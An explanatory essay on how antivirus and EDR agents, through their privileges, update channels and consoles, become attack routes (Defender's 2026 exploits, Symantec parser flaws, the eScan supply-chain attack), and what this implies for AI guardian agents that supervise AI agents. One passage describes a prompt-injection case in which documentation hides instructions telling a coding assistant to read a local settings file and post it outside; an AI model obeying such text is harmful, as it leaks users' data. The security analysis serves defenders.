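# Security software that becomes the weakness, and what it implies for AI guardian agents

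## What security software can do on a computer, and what an AI guardian agent is

An endpoint agent is a security program that runs permanently on a computer or phone. Antivirus programs are the most familiar kind. Companies install endpoint agents on most of their laptops and servers, and Windows comes with one, Microsoft Defender Antivirus, already active. Endpoint agents are meant to find and stop malicious software (malware), which requires more power over the machine than almost any other program has. That power becomes dangerous if the agent malfunctions or someone else takes control of it. The same problem now arises for AI guardian agents, which are AI systems that run continuously with high privileges to protect a person, an organisation or other AI systems.

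### What happens when a file arrives

When someone double-clicks an invoice downloaded from an e-mail on Windows, the request to open the file passes through a filter before it reaches the disk. The filter is a small component that the antivirus maker has inserted between programs and stored files. OSR, a company that trains developers of Windows drivers, describes the usual sequence: the filter intercepts and suspends the request, a companion service scans the file, and the filter then cancels the request or lets it complete. According to Microsoft's *About file system filter drivers*, a filter can "log, observe, modify, or even prevent" an operation.

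The scan begins on the machine. The service opens the file, unpacks it if it is a compressed archive, and compares the contents with rules that describe known malware. Microsoft says Defender also runs small machine-learning models, checks how programs behave, and, if the result is still unclear, sends metadata about the file to the company's servers. The metadata can include the file's size and signer, the web address it came from, the program that launched it, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. An answer often comes back within milliseconds. In some cases Defender keeps the file from opening until the answer arrives, and in others it lets the file open during the check.

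If the metadata isn't enough to judge the file, the servers can request the file and run it in isolation to see what it does. During the online check, users see a message about a "cloud security scan", which appears for unfamiliar programs, scripts and macros from the internet, according to Microsoft's *What is a cloud security scan?* If the file is judged harmful, the agent blocks it, usually deletes or quarantines it, and reports the detection.

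### Where the agent sits and who can command it

The filter runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Other programs depend on the kernel for almost everything. When a word processor saves a letter, for example, the kernel writes the file to disk. Code in the kernel has unrestricted access, and a crash there stops the whole machine, not just one program.

Programs outside the kernel run in user mode, where what they can do depends on the account they run under. The account with the most access is normally SYSTEM on Windows and root on Mac and Linux. On a shared family computer, one person's programs normally cannot open another person's private folder, but a program running as SYSTEM or root generally can. Scanning services tend to run as SYSTEM or root because they have to check everyone's files.

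Organisations mostly buy a stronger kind of endpoint agent, called endpoint detection and response (EDR). An EDR agent also records activity on the machine, reports it to a central service and can carry out remote commands. If an accountant's laptop starts contacting an unknown server at night, security staff can look up which program opened the connection and what started that program.

Telemetry is the data that an agent sends back to its vendor or operator. Microsoft says its EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, collects file names, sizes and hashes, running processes, entries in the registry (the Windows database of settings), network connections and details of the device. Customers can collect more by writing their own rules, a feature Microsoft made generally available in May 2026. Each rule can gather up to 75,000 events per device in 24 hours.

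Staff direct their agents from a management console, a central program that lists every device. From there, an analyst can pick a laptop and open a remote shell, a window for typing commands that run on that machine. Microsoft's documented commands include one that fetches a file of up to 3 GB and one that runs a script from a shared library. An organisation can have up to 50 sessions open at once. Only staff with the right permissions can start a session, and the console logs each command.

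The vendor can send new code, detection rules or models to installed agents through an update channel. A laptop can therefore receive rules for a new worm within a day of its discovery, without the owner doing anything. Microsoft says Defender receives new versions of its scanning engine and the surrounding program each month, and new rules more often.

### Five properties that protect and endanger

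Five properties make this protection possible, and the same five make the agent dangerous.

An endpoint agent has to process files to check them, including hostile ones, so anyone who can send an e-mail attachment can choose what the scanner processes. The scanner therefore needs code for many file formats, and code that interprets complicated input often contains exploitable mistakes. Disk encryption does not keep files from the scanner. OSR points out that an antivirus filter has to sit above any encryption filter because it needs the decrypted contents.

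Security software also runs with high privileges. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security tools use the kernel because code there can see the whole system, handle heavy network traffic faster, and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs do. But kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". Microsoft advises keeping only a small sensor in the kernel and doing the rest, including handling updates, in user mode.

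A year later, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview that would let selected security vendors build antivirus products that run entirely outside the kernel. This should make it easier to recover from a faulty agent. The agent would still be powerful, because a scanner with SYSTEM rights can read every user's files and shut down their programs.

The agent also accepts updates and commands remotely. Updates install automatically, because a vendor that had to wait for each owner's consent would reach many machines too late. This means bad updates install automatically too. Microsoft now requires security vendors to release updates to one group of machines at a time and to monitor the results.

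The console gives similar reach to the customer's own staff and to anyone who obtains their credentials. Some commands no longer need a human to send them. Microsoft reports that Defender, in a preview from May 2026, can cut a compromised device off from most of the network by itself, though the isolation is temporary and staff can lift it at any time.

Defender also sends data to Microsoft. By default, it automatically sends suspicious files of types that seldom hold personal data, and asks the user about the others. An organisation can choose to send all suspicious files, which Microsoft recommends as the safer setting against phishing, or none, though Defender still sends metadata about detections. Microsoft writes that this metadata contains no personal data and that it hashes details such as file names. But its own examples of metadata include geographical location and the network addresses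 a program connects to, so whether the metadata is free of personal data depends on what counts as personal.

The fifth property is resistance to removal. Malware that has gained administrator rights may try to switch the antivirus off, and vendors want their products to withstand this, as well as what Microsoft calls "malicious insiders". Windows helps by starting approved antivirus drivers early in the boot process and protecting key antivirus processes. These protections apply whether or not the antivirus is trustworthy. An owner who no longer trusts it may find it hard to remove, and an attacker who has taken it over benefits from the same defences.

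Removing any of these properties would make security software less effective. A scanner that avoided hostile files would find no malware, and if anybody could switch it off, an intruder soon would. Designers can, however, limit how far each property extends.

### Gartner's guardian agents

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks with tools that let it, for example, read files, run commands or send messages. The market research company Gartner coined the term "guardian agent" for AI that watches over such agents. Its Market Guide of February 2026, as quoted in an article that the vendor Orchid Security contributed to The Hacker News, defines guardian agents as systems that "supervise AI agents, helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries". The Gartner analyst Avivah Litan said in IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready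 to disrupt the market* (2026) that they make sure agents "do what they're told" and that nobody hijacks them.

Gartner requires a guardian to make each AI agent's actions traceable, continuously assess whether the agents remain secure and compliant, and inspect and enforce while they act. A product that only monitors agents does not qualify, according to *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a third party's notes on the guide. According to the notes, a guardian should apply fixed rules first, because they are fast and need little computing power, then statistical checks on behaviour, and only then a language model's judgement, unless the case is ambiguous or the stakes are high. Antivirus software works in much the same order, running quick local checks before an analysis elsewhere that needs more computing power.

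The guide also argues that guardians should be independent of the companies whose AI agents they supervise. A cloud provider's safeguards cover only its own cloud, so a business with agents in several clouds needs a layer above them all. This seems right about coverage, but such a layer needs a very large access scope (everything an agent can read, change or send, and for how long), and Gartner itself adds that the guardians also need guarding.

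The guide describes current deployments of guardian agents as "mainly prototypes or pilots". Gartner estimates that businesses spend less than 1% of their AI agent budgets on guardians, a share it expects to reach 5–7% by 2028. Gartner (2025) expected guardian agents to take at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030, but the 2026 guide, according to the third party's notes, lowers that forecast to at least 6%, or more than $3 billion a year.

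That dollar figure seems to be 6% of another firm's estimate, also in the notes, for the whole AI agent market in 2030: 6% of $52.6 billion is about $3.2 billion. AgilePoint, a vendor that distributes the guide, advertises 46% annual growth for guardian agents, but this appears to be the forecast for the whole market.

Estimates of how many enterprises use AI agents also differ widely. Gartner's survey of 2,501 executives in mid-2025 found that 17% had deployed them, while a survey of security chiefs that year by the investment firm Team8 found that nearly 70% of enterprises were running them. A broader forecast from Gartner (2026) puts the market for all products that secure AI, of which guardian agents are only a part, at about $2.8 billion in 2026 and almost $4.8 billion in 2027.

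### A wider sense, and some current products

Gartner defines a guardian agent as AI that guards other AI, but it does not always keep to that definition. In one example from its *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, the agent monitors a person rather than an AI: parents use it to check that a teenager with a new licence has arrived safely.

Here, an AI guardian agent is any AI system that runs persistently with high privileges to protect a person, an organisation or other AI agents. This includes Gartner's supervisors, as well as an AI that guards someone's phone against fraud or monitors a company's network. The definition is broader than Gartner's because any of these systems can have the five properties.

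Microsoft offers examples of both senses. In June 2026 it added a preview feature to Defender for Endpoint that protects AI agents running on a Windows computer. So far it covers the coding assistants Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. According to Microsoft, Defender reads the user's prompt, each tool call the assistant is about to make, and each response the tool returns, and it can either block the next step or only record the problem.

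Microsoft requires a company using it to run Defender as the active antivirus program on the machine and to accept beta updates. The guardian can then read what a programmer types to the assistant and much of what the assistant reads on the programmer's behalf. It performs a quick check at fixed points and makes no plans of its own, so it may be closer to antivirus software than to the guardian agents Gartner describes. A related service applies the same three checks to all the AI agents a company manages through Microsoft's Agent 365.

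These checks address prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. In Microsoft's example, a coding assistant opens a page of documentation that contains hidden instructions to read a local settings file and post its contents to an outside address. Microsoft warns that AI agents "can't reliably separate trusted content from hidden instructions". A guardian built on a language model has to read the same material and can have the same difficulty.

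Security Copilot agents, also from Microsoft, fit the wider sense. They work for a company's security team and include the Phishing Triage Agent and the Vulnerability Remediation Agent. They analyse signals from the company's systems and recommend actions, and Microsoft requires a user or administrator to approve an action before they carry it out. They can run in the background on a schedule, and they store feedback from staff and use it in later work.

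Each Microsoft Security Copilot agent needs an identity to log in with. This can be a dedicated identity with only the permissions the agent needs, or an existing user account, whose access the agent inherits while it is active. Microsoft recommends the dedicated identity, but for now only its own agents can have one, so agents from partner companies have to use a user account. If a partner's agent draws on data from Microsoft products such as Defender, a Global Administrator, who holds one of the most powerful roles in an organisation's Microsoft systems, must also approve its permissions, according to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*. A partner's agent may well end up with broader access than Microsoft's own agents, unless the customer sets up a restricted account for it.

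When an agent logs in as one person but works for a whole company, it can be unclear whom it serves. A principal is a party whose instructions an agent should follow or whose interests it should serve. The term comes from law and economics, where a house seller is the principal of an estate agent. A guardian on a work laptop may have several principals at once. The employee uses the machine, the employer pays for the protection, and the vendor can change the guardian's behaviour with an update. They may disagree about whether the guardian should read the employee's private messages.

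## How attackers use flaws in antivirus software to take over a machine

An attacker who finds an exploitable flaw in an endpoint agent can use the agent's privileges. On Windows this usually means SYSTEM rights, and occasionally control of the kernel. Some flaws are in the code that reads suspicious files, and others are in how the agent deletes, restores or copies files after scanning them. Attackers also install security vendors' drivers on machines whose owners never bought the product, because Windows trusts those drivers.

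### Malformed files

A scanner reads a file using a parser, which is code that turns the file's raw bytes into structured data. A badly written parser uses the file's description of its own contents without checking it. Suppose a compressed file lists the size of its contents as 1,000 bytes when they actually take up 5,000. The parser reserves only 1,000 bytes of memory, so the other 4,000 bytes overwrite whatever the program had stored next to that memory. If an attacker has chosen those extra bytes carefully, the scanner may run the attacker's instructions with all of the scanner's own rights.

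Any program that opens files can have this flaw, and PDF readers and web browsers have had many. It is worse in a scanner because the scanner examines a malicious PDF as soon as it arrives, even if the user never opens it. Scanners also examine files in formats that most users have never heard of.

In *How to Compromise the Enterprise Endpoint* (2016), Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, described a series of parsing flaws in the scanning engine of Symantec, then one of the largest antivirus vendors. One was in the code that unpacked programs compressed with a tool called ASPack. On Windows, Symantec ran this code inside the kernel, so a malformed file could corrupt the kernel's memory. An attacker only had to e-mail the file or send a link to it. On Mac and Linux, the same flaw gave the attacker root access.

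Symantec used the same engine in its corporate products and its Norton line for consumers, so one flaw affected nearly all of them. Ormandy also found that Symantec had copied open-source unpacking code into its products and had not updated it for at least seven years. Unpacking a file doesn't require kernel rights, but Symantec did it in the kernel, so an ordinary programming mistake could let an attacker take over the whole machine. Symantec released fixes by the end of June 2016 and said it knew of no attacks.

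A year later, in May 2017, Natalie Silvanovich and Ormandy, both at Project Zero, found a comparable flaw in Microsoft's engine, catalogued as CVE-2017-0290. The engine contained an interpreter that ran JavaScript-like code found in files to check whether it was harmful. The interpreter sometimes treated one type of value as another, and an attacker could exploit this to take control of the interpreter, which ran as SYSTEM with nothing to isolate it from the rest of the machine. Here too, an e-mail that the recipient never read could be enough. Microsoft released a fix within days and said it had seen no sign of attacks.

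Parsing flaws still turn up in Defender. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) fixed one that let a malicious file overflow the engine's memory, and rated it critical. The attacker needed no account on the machine but had to persuade a user to take several steps that ended with Defender scanning a quarantined file. Another memory flaw in the same engine, *CVE-2026-55012*, has "remote" in its title, but Microsoft notes that the attack itself has to run locally. Both flaws look harder to exploit than the 2017 one.

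### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described a different kind of mistake in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that rented out computer time had a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it recorded usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

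A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone else. In the original example, a compiler's programmers had given it no way to distinguish its own permissions from the user's when it opened a file. The compiler had no parsing flaw and ran no hostile code.

Antivirus software can easily become a confused deputy because it works on files that other people control. Suppose the software finds malware in a user's Downloads folder and prepares to delete it. If an attacker turns the folder into a link to a Windows system folder between the check and the deletion, the software may instead delete a file there that the attacker had no permission to delete but the software did. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

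The gap may last only a fraction of a second, but the attacker can choose when it starts by using a harmless test file that antivirus programs treat as malware by convention. The attacker may also be able to lengthen the gap. The security company Huntress analysed a 2026 exploit against Defender and found that it made Defender wait for a file the attacker had locked, so the attacker no longer had to rely on split-second timing.

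Programmers can reduce the risk by having the agent open a file once and keep using that open file instead of looking up its name again. They can also have the agent use the user's limited rights while it handles their files. Antivirus software can't always work with limited rights, because it sometimes has to remove malware that the user has no right to delete. Cleaning up can also involve several locations, such as a backup, a quarantine folder and a folder that synchronises with cloud storage, and each gives an attacker another chance to make a swap.

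Like Microsoft, Trend Micro has had this problem. *Trend Micro Apex One Virus Scan Engine Link Following Local Privilege Escalation* (2026), an advisory from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports flaws, describes how an attacker could use a file-system link to make Trend Micro's scanning driver delete any file on the machine. Deleting the right file can be enough to gain SYSTEM rights, because some Windows components behave unsafely when a file they expect is missing. The attacker first needed to be able to run programs on the machine with ordinary rights. An anonymous researcher reported the flaw in August 2024, and the advisory came out in March 2026.

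### Drivers that attackers bring along

Windows normally loads a driver into the kernel only if it has an accepted digital signature. The signature shows where the driver came from and that nobody has altered it since, but the driver can still have flaws. An attacker who already has administrator rights can therefore install an old signed driver with a known flaw and exploit the flaw to act in the kernel. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver".

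Security vendors' drivers are especially useful to attackers. An antivirus driver needs to be able to delete locked files and terminate processes that resist being closed, so the attacker doesn't have to write code for either.

In *When Guardians Become Predators* (2024), the security company Trellix described malware that carried a genuine Avast driver made to fight rootkits, which are programs that hide deep in the operating system. The malware installed the driver and used it to terminate any running process on a built-in list of 142, most of them belonging to security products from various vendors. Windows protects some of these processes even from administrators, but not from a driver in the kernel.

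Trend Micro had reported in 2022 that a ransomware group was using the same driver. Avast replied that it had fixed the flaw in June 2021 and that Microsoft had blocked the old version on Windows 10 and 11. The malware in Trellix's report still used the old driver in 2024, and would have worked wherever Microsoft's block was missing or switched off. Fixing the product protects Avast's customers, but attackers can keep copies of the old driver and use them against people who have never installed Avast.

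### April 2026: BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend

In April 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse began publishing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for Microsoft products. Many were zero-days, meaning no fix existed when they became public. The researcher was angry about how Microsoft had handled earlier reports. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies the researcher as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany. The security company Cyderes (2026) counted fifteen of these exploits by early September, and Defender was the most frequent target.

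| Exploit | Made public in 2026 | Microsoft's fix | Known use in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | Early April | April 14 | Yes, including ransomware |
| RedSun | By April 16 | May 19 | Yes |
| UnDefend | By April 16 | May | Yes |
| RoguePlanet | June 9 | July 8 | None reported |
| ShieldBreak | August 11 or 12 | September 3 | None reported |
| ShieldCrash | September 8 | No advisory when Cyderes tested it | None reported |
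| SignDrop | November 10 | None by mid-November | None reported |

BlueHammer and RedSun are privilege escalation exploits, which give higher rights to someone who can already run programs on the machine. Both turn Defender into a confused deputy, a program that an attacker causes to misuse its own rights. According to Huntress, BlueHammer caused Defender to read the protected Windows database of password data instead of an update file, and to save a copy where the attacker could open it. RedSun abused the way Defender restores certain files from cloud folders. Defender put a file back in its original location, but the attacker had redirected that location to a Windows system folder.

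UnDefend locks the files that contain Defender's new detection rules, so Defender can't use them. An ordinary user can run UnDefend, but it gives the attacker no extra rights. Defender recovers when UnDefend stops.

Attackers tried BlueHammer before Microsoft fixed it. On April 10 Huntress saw a copy on a customer's machine, where Defender detected and quarantined it. RedSun and UnDefend followed on April 16. The intruders had apparently entered through a compromised VPN account (a login for remote access to the company's network), and they typed commands by hand to look around. None of the tools seems to have succeeded, and Huntress noted that the intruders made several mistakes using UnDefend.

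SOCRadar's *BlueHammer, RedSun, and UnDefend* (2026) cites Huntress for the claim that attackers had used the exploits to take full control of real machines, but this goes beyond what Huntress reported. Later evidence for BlueHammer is stronger. Cyderes reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed on June 30 that ransomware operators were exploiting BlueHammer, less than three months after its release.

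CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and US federal civilian agencies have to fix each one by a deadline. It added BlueHammer on April 22 with a deadline of May 6, according to *CVE-2026-33825* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Agencies had to apply Microsoft's fix or other protective measures, or stop using the product if none were available. On May 20, CISA (2026) added two more Defender flaws, which Notebookcheck's *Microsoft issues emergency Defender patches for two actively exploited zero-days* (2026) matched to RedSun and UnDefend. NVD lists a June 3 deadline for RedSun.

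Microsoft's records only partly match CISA's. Microsoft says in its RedSun advisory that it detected exploitation, and Help Net Security reports that the company also acknowledged attacks using the flaw behind UnDefend. But Microsoft marked the BlueHammer flaw as not exploited, and it last revised that advisory on April 30, before CISA added the ransomware warning. CISA requires evidence of active exploitation before it lists a flaw, so its status for BlueHammer is probably more reliable.

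The deadlines could not protect anyone before a fix existed. RedSun was public for at least 33 days before Microsoft fixed it, and Huntress saw attackers try it on the first day.

### Fixes and claimed bypasses, June to November

Naceri released RoguePlanet, which exploited another race between check and use, on June 9, the day of Microsoft's monthly security updates. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw a week later and fixed it on July 8. TechSpot's *Microsoft's patch for a Windows Defender 0-day* (2026) reports that Naceri soon claimed the new engine let an attacker with a specially prepared file server make Defender quarantine huge files until the disk was full. This could disrupt the machine but would not give the attacker SYSTEM rights.

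ShieldBreak followed in August. It gained SYSTEM rights by changing the contents of a file while Defender was fetching it from a simulated cloud folder. Microsoft acknowledged ShieldBreak on August 14 and released a fix on September 3.

Naceri presented ShieldBreak as a bypass of the RoguePlanet fix. Cyderes agreed, but two other experts, Will Dormann of Tharros Labs and Kevin Beaumont, did not. In SecurityWeek's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'ShieldBreak'* (2026), Beaumont points out that RoguePlanet used virtual disks to misdirect the quarantine process, whereas ShieldBreak interfered with a cloud file during a scan. They disagree partly about what counts as a "bypass". Microsoft may well have closed the route RoguePlanet used while leaving other ways to misdirect Defender's privileged file operations.

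It is less clear whether ShieldCrash, released on September 8, works. Naceri claimed that it got around the ShieldBreak fix and could read any file with SYSTEM rights. Cyderes ran the code on an updated Windows 11 machine and tried to read three protected files. Each time, the exploit produced a 2,505,480-byte copy of an ordinary Windows library that it had set aside earlier. A screenshot Naceri had published showed an output file of about the same size, so the original demonstration may have failed as well.

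Cyderes traced the failure to a log file that Defender still had open, which blocked a later step. No security check had stopped the attack, and a version of the code that waits longer might succeed, so the failure doesn't prove that Microsoft's fix worked. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of ShieldCrash in attacks.

Ensar Seker, SOCRadar's security chief, argued in SecurityWeek's *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026) that the successive bypasses suggested a need for a more comprehensive redesign. His argument relies on both bypasses being real, which is doubtful, but the case for a redesign doesn't depend on them. BlueHammer, RedSun, RoguePlanet and ShieldBreak all worked by misdirecting file operations that Defender carried out with high privileges, and fixing one route at a time had not stopped such attacks.

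Kovacs reported another Defender exploit on September 22, and SignDrop followed on November 10. SignDrop exploits a flaw in the Windows component that keeps log files for other programs. This component creates a small companion file next to each log, and whoever controls the log also controls the companion. TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path* (2026) explains that the exploit gets Defender to open a log prepared by the attacker. The component then uses Defender's rights to create the companion file, which the attacker can use to gain SYSTEM rights. Microsoft had introduced these companion files to help stop attackers from tampering with logs.

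SignDrop works on few machines so far. Dormann could reproduce it only on machines that ran the 2026 version of Windows 11 and had been set up more than 90 days earlier. Just one of Dormann's own machines met both conditions. Microsoft said that it had seen no attacks and that Defender already blocked the exploit. TechSpot did not expect a fix before the December 8 updates.

### Kaspersky, CrowdStrike and Avast

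Naceri also released exploits for other vendors' products, including HardBreacher, which targeted Kaspersky Endpoint Security. In SecurityWeek's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops 'HardBreacher' Kaspersky Product Exploit*, Naceri describes the code as barely working but says that someone who takes over the program's user interface can stop the program or make it grant and block access to files. If so, the interface had far more authority over the protective service than showing alerts requires. Kaspersky said it had fixed the flaw through an automatic update.

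On September 7, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* (Arghire, 2026) reported three more releases, each of which opens a command window with SYSTEM rights. The CrowdStrike exploit, FalconFlank, targets the Windows version of the company's Falcon endpoint agent. SOCRadar calls FalconFlank an "alleged" zero-day, and ShieldCrash failed when Cyderes tested it, so the releases may not all work as claimed.

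The releases suggest that this kind of mistake is common in privileged software. Graphics hardware makers such as Nvidia, like antivirus makers, install services and drivers with high privileges. But security products give attackers more opportunities, because they have to handle hostile files and ordinary users can trigger their privileged actions.

### Is the antivirus itself the vulnerability?

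Some software engineers have concluded that antivirus programs do more harm than good. Robert O'Callahan, a former Firefox developer, argued in *Disable Your Antivirus Software (Except Microsoft's)* (2017) that there was negligible evidence that major products from companies other than Microsoft improved security overall. He thought they probably made it worse, because they added flaws of their own and interfered with browsers' built-in defences. Less than four months later, Project Zero found the severe flaw in Microsoft's engine.

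The claim is almost literally true of Defender's 2026 flaws. Microsoft's advisories on BlueHammer, RedSun, RoguePlanet and ShieldBreak state that machines with Defender disabled are "not in an exploitable state". But Dormann found that RoguePlanet, unlike ShieldBreak, did not need Defender to be active. The two statements may refer to different settings, since a user can pause Defender's live scanning without disabling the program completely. Either way, the flaws were in Defender, so a machine without it would not have had them.

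Removing Defender would not necessarily have kept the attackers out, because the privilege escalation exploits work only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. In the intrusion that Huntress investigated, the attackers probably got that access through a compromised VPN account. With no antivirus program on the machine, they would still have had that access and could have read whatever the user could read.

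SYSTEM rights let an intruder open other users' files, collect passwords that may work on other machines, switch off security tools, and stay on the machine after a restart. These rights matter a great deal on a company's computers, where most employees don't have administrator rights. They probably matter less on a home computer with one user, because any program the user runs can already open that user's most valuable files.

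An attacker who couldn't use Defender to gain higher rights would have plenty of other software to try. Microsoft fixed a record 974 flaws across its products in September 2026, according to SecurityWeek, though not all of them would help an attacker gain higher rights.

Removing the antivirus also creates a risk, which is harder to measure. Microsoft's Security Intelligence Report for the second half of 2012 found that computers without up-to-date protection were on average 5.5 times as likely to be infected. The figure is old, and Microsoft has an interest in the answer. People who leave protection off may also install fewer updates, for example, so the lack of antivirus may not account for the whole difference.

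Attackers' behavior is perhaps better evidence. The malware in Trellix's report carried a driver used mainly to shut down security products, and the intruders that Huntress watched tried to block Defender's updates. They would have little reason to do this if the products did not hinder them. Defender also stopped the copy of BlueHammer that Huntress found on April 10, four days before Microsoft fixed the flaw that BlueHammer exploited.

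The claim is strongest for parsing flaws like Symantec's, which could let an attacker with no prior access take over a machine through its antivirus by sending an e-mail. It is weaker for the 2026 exploits, which made an existing intrusion worse. For most people, keeping an updated antivirus program is probably still safer than having none. A vendor can make that choice easier by reducing what an attacker gains from taking over the scanner.

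### What Defender's sandbox can contain

In 2018, Microsoft announced in *Windows Defender Antivirus can now run in a sandbox* that Defender could inspect files in a sandbox, a separate process with very few rights. Web browsers had used sandboxes for years, but Microsoft said Defender was the first complete antivirus product to have one. At first users had to switch it on themselves, while Microsoft gradually enabled it for people who test early versions of Windows.

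With the sandbox on, Defender runs as at least two processes. The main service keeps its high privileges, and the restricted process parses files. An attacker who uses a malformed file to take over the parser controls only the restricted process and needs a second flaw to get out of it. Microsoft had to limit how often the processes communicate, because Defender checks files while other programs wait for them, and constant requests would slow down the whole computer.

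This is a good defense against the flaws of 2016 and 2017. If Microsoft's JavaScript interpreter had run in such a sandbox, the mistake that Silvanovich and Ormandy found would not have directly given an attacker SYSTEM rights. But the sandbox does not make parsing flaws harmless. Microsoft still rated the memory flaw of May 2026 critical, which suggests the company doesn't rely on the sandbox to contain every such flaw.

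The sandbox does much less against confused deputies. Some part of Defender needs high privileges to install updates, quarantine malware and restore files. BlueHammer misdirected an update, RedSun a restoration, and RoguePlanet the quarantine process, and none of them had to take over a parser. RedSun even depended on Defender correctly recognising the harmless test file, because the detection started the cleanup that the exploit misdirected.

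Moving Defender out of the kernel would not stop these attacks either if it kept its SYSTEM rights. To stop them, the privileged part of Defender would have to check where a file operation leads at the moment it carries out the operation. It would also need narrower rights, so that a process that restores a user's document could not write to the Windows system folder.

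## Updates and management consoles that reach every machine at once

Someone who controls a vendor's update server or an organisation's management console can reach thousands or millions of machines without exploiting any flaw on them, whereas a flaw in Defender has to be exploited one machine at a time. The agents install updates and carry out commands by design, so an honest mistake can spread as far as an attack.

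### How an update travels from the vendor to the machine

When a security vendor finishes a new detection rule or a new version of its program, it packs the files together and signs them. To sign a file, it computes the file's hash and combines that with a secret number called a private key. Every installed agent holds a matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't produce one. The vendor then copies the package to its update servers, often one cluster per region. Agents regularly contact a cluster, download whatever is new, check the signatures, and install the update with SYSTEM or root rights.

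When an agent downloads an update, an encrypted connection (HTTPS) confirms that the agent has reached the vendor's server and that nobody has changed the file on the way. Before installing the update, the agent can check the signature to confirm that the vendor produced the file. If an attacker has broken into the update server, a bad file will pass the first check because it comes from the right server. The signature check can still stop it, as long as the vendor keeps its private key somewhere else and the agent refuses any file that fails.

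The antivirus product eScan, from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies, shows what can happen without these checks. Milánek and Rubín describe in *GuptiMiner* how attackers intercepted eScan updates sent over an unencrypted connection and swapped in a malicious package. eScan unpacked it and loaded the attackers' code, which ran with eScan's privileges. According to *CVE-2024-13990* (2025), a vulnerability database entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, eScan accepted such packages "without robust cryptographic verification".

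Milánek and Rubín, who investigated the attacks for Avast, report that eScan confirmed a fix in July 2023. But eScan says the problem dates to 2018 and 2019, when it received about 18 support tickets, and that it dealt with the problem then. It also advised customers then to switch to HTTPS updates "wherever possible", which suggests that some were still updating without encryption.

Security vendors also have a reason to test less than other software makers. While they test a rule for detecting a new attack, the attack still works on their customers' machines. Many therefore send detection rules by a faster route than program code. At CrowdStrike, new versions of the Falcon endpoint agent went through automated and manual tests, then a staged rollout that began on the company's own computers (CrowdStrike, 2024). Until the summer of 2024, however, its detection rules went to customers everywhere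 after an automated check.

Microsoft's certification of Windows drivers leaves a similar gap. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows version of Falcon for certification along with the rules current at the time. Rules it writes later reach the certified driver without further certification.

### The eScan attack of January 20, 2026

In January 2026 attackers used eScan's update channel again, this time from inside the company's own infrastructure. They gained access to the configuration of a regional update server and put a malicious file where customers' machines would fetch it. In a statement in SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*, eScan said the file was available for about two hours on January 20. How the attackers got into the server was still unknown when The Hacker News (2026) covered the attack.

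Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) reports that the update replaced Reload.exe on customers' machines. eScan starts this component automatically, so the false version ran without users opening anything. It ran scripts that deleted some of eScan's files, including a remote support program, and excluded the Windows and Program Files folders from eScan's scans. The scripts also tried to change the hosts file, a local list of server addresses, to block requests to eScan's update servers.

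Before continuing, the malware checked for analysis tools and other security products, including Kaspersky's, and stopped if it found any. Otherwise it installed a program that contacted the attackers' servers for more instructions. A scheduled task called CorelDefrag, listed among Windows' disk maintenance jobs, started this program every day at a random time. The malware also replaced another eScan component with one that could restart the infection if someone deleted the task.

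That component wrote the current date into the file where eScan records its last update, so a user who opened eScan's window would have seen a recent date even though no updates were arriving. When Kaspersky's researchers ran the malware on a test machine, eScan's self-protection blocked the change to the hosts file. Updates still failed, but eScan displayed the message "The operation completed successfully".

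eScan isolated the affected servers within an hour and took its worldwide update system offline for more than eight, according to the company's account in Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026). But it couldn't repair the infected machines remotely, since the malware had blocked the channel that would have carried the repair. Customers had to get a repair tool from technical support and run it themselves.

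Kaspersky found hundreds of machines that had encountered the malware, mostly in India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and the Philippines. The true number is probably higher, because Kaspersky can see only machines that run its own products, and few people install two antivirus programs. eScan told SecurityWeek that the attack affected "a small subset" of its customers, but declined to give a number. It also said it had found no evidence that the malware downloaded anything further. Kaspersky showed that the malware was capable of doing so, and both may be right.

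Kaspersky thought the attack was easy to detect because the malware used familiar techniques and ran outside the kernel. The attack could have been worse, since attackers with the same access to a security product's updates could have tried to install kernel code.

### A stolen signature or an invalid one

Reports disagree about the signature on the false Reload.exe. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) wrote that the attackers had allegedly signed their files with a compromised eScan certificate, which made the files look legitimate. Kaspersky calls the signature "fake, invalid". BleepingComputer reported that the certificate appeared to be eScan's but that Windows and the scanning service VirusTotal both showed the signature as invalid, according to a copy of its article posted to a security forum (andytan, 2026, *eScan confirms update server breached to push malicious update*). *When Security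 Software Becomes the Threat* (2026), by the security company Dream, leaves the matter open, describing the certificate as invalid "in certain verification scenarios".

These accounts can be reconciled. Certificates are public, so anyone can copy one from a genuine program and attach it to another file, but only someone with the private key can produce a signature that matches the new file's contents.

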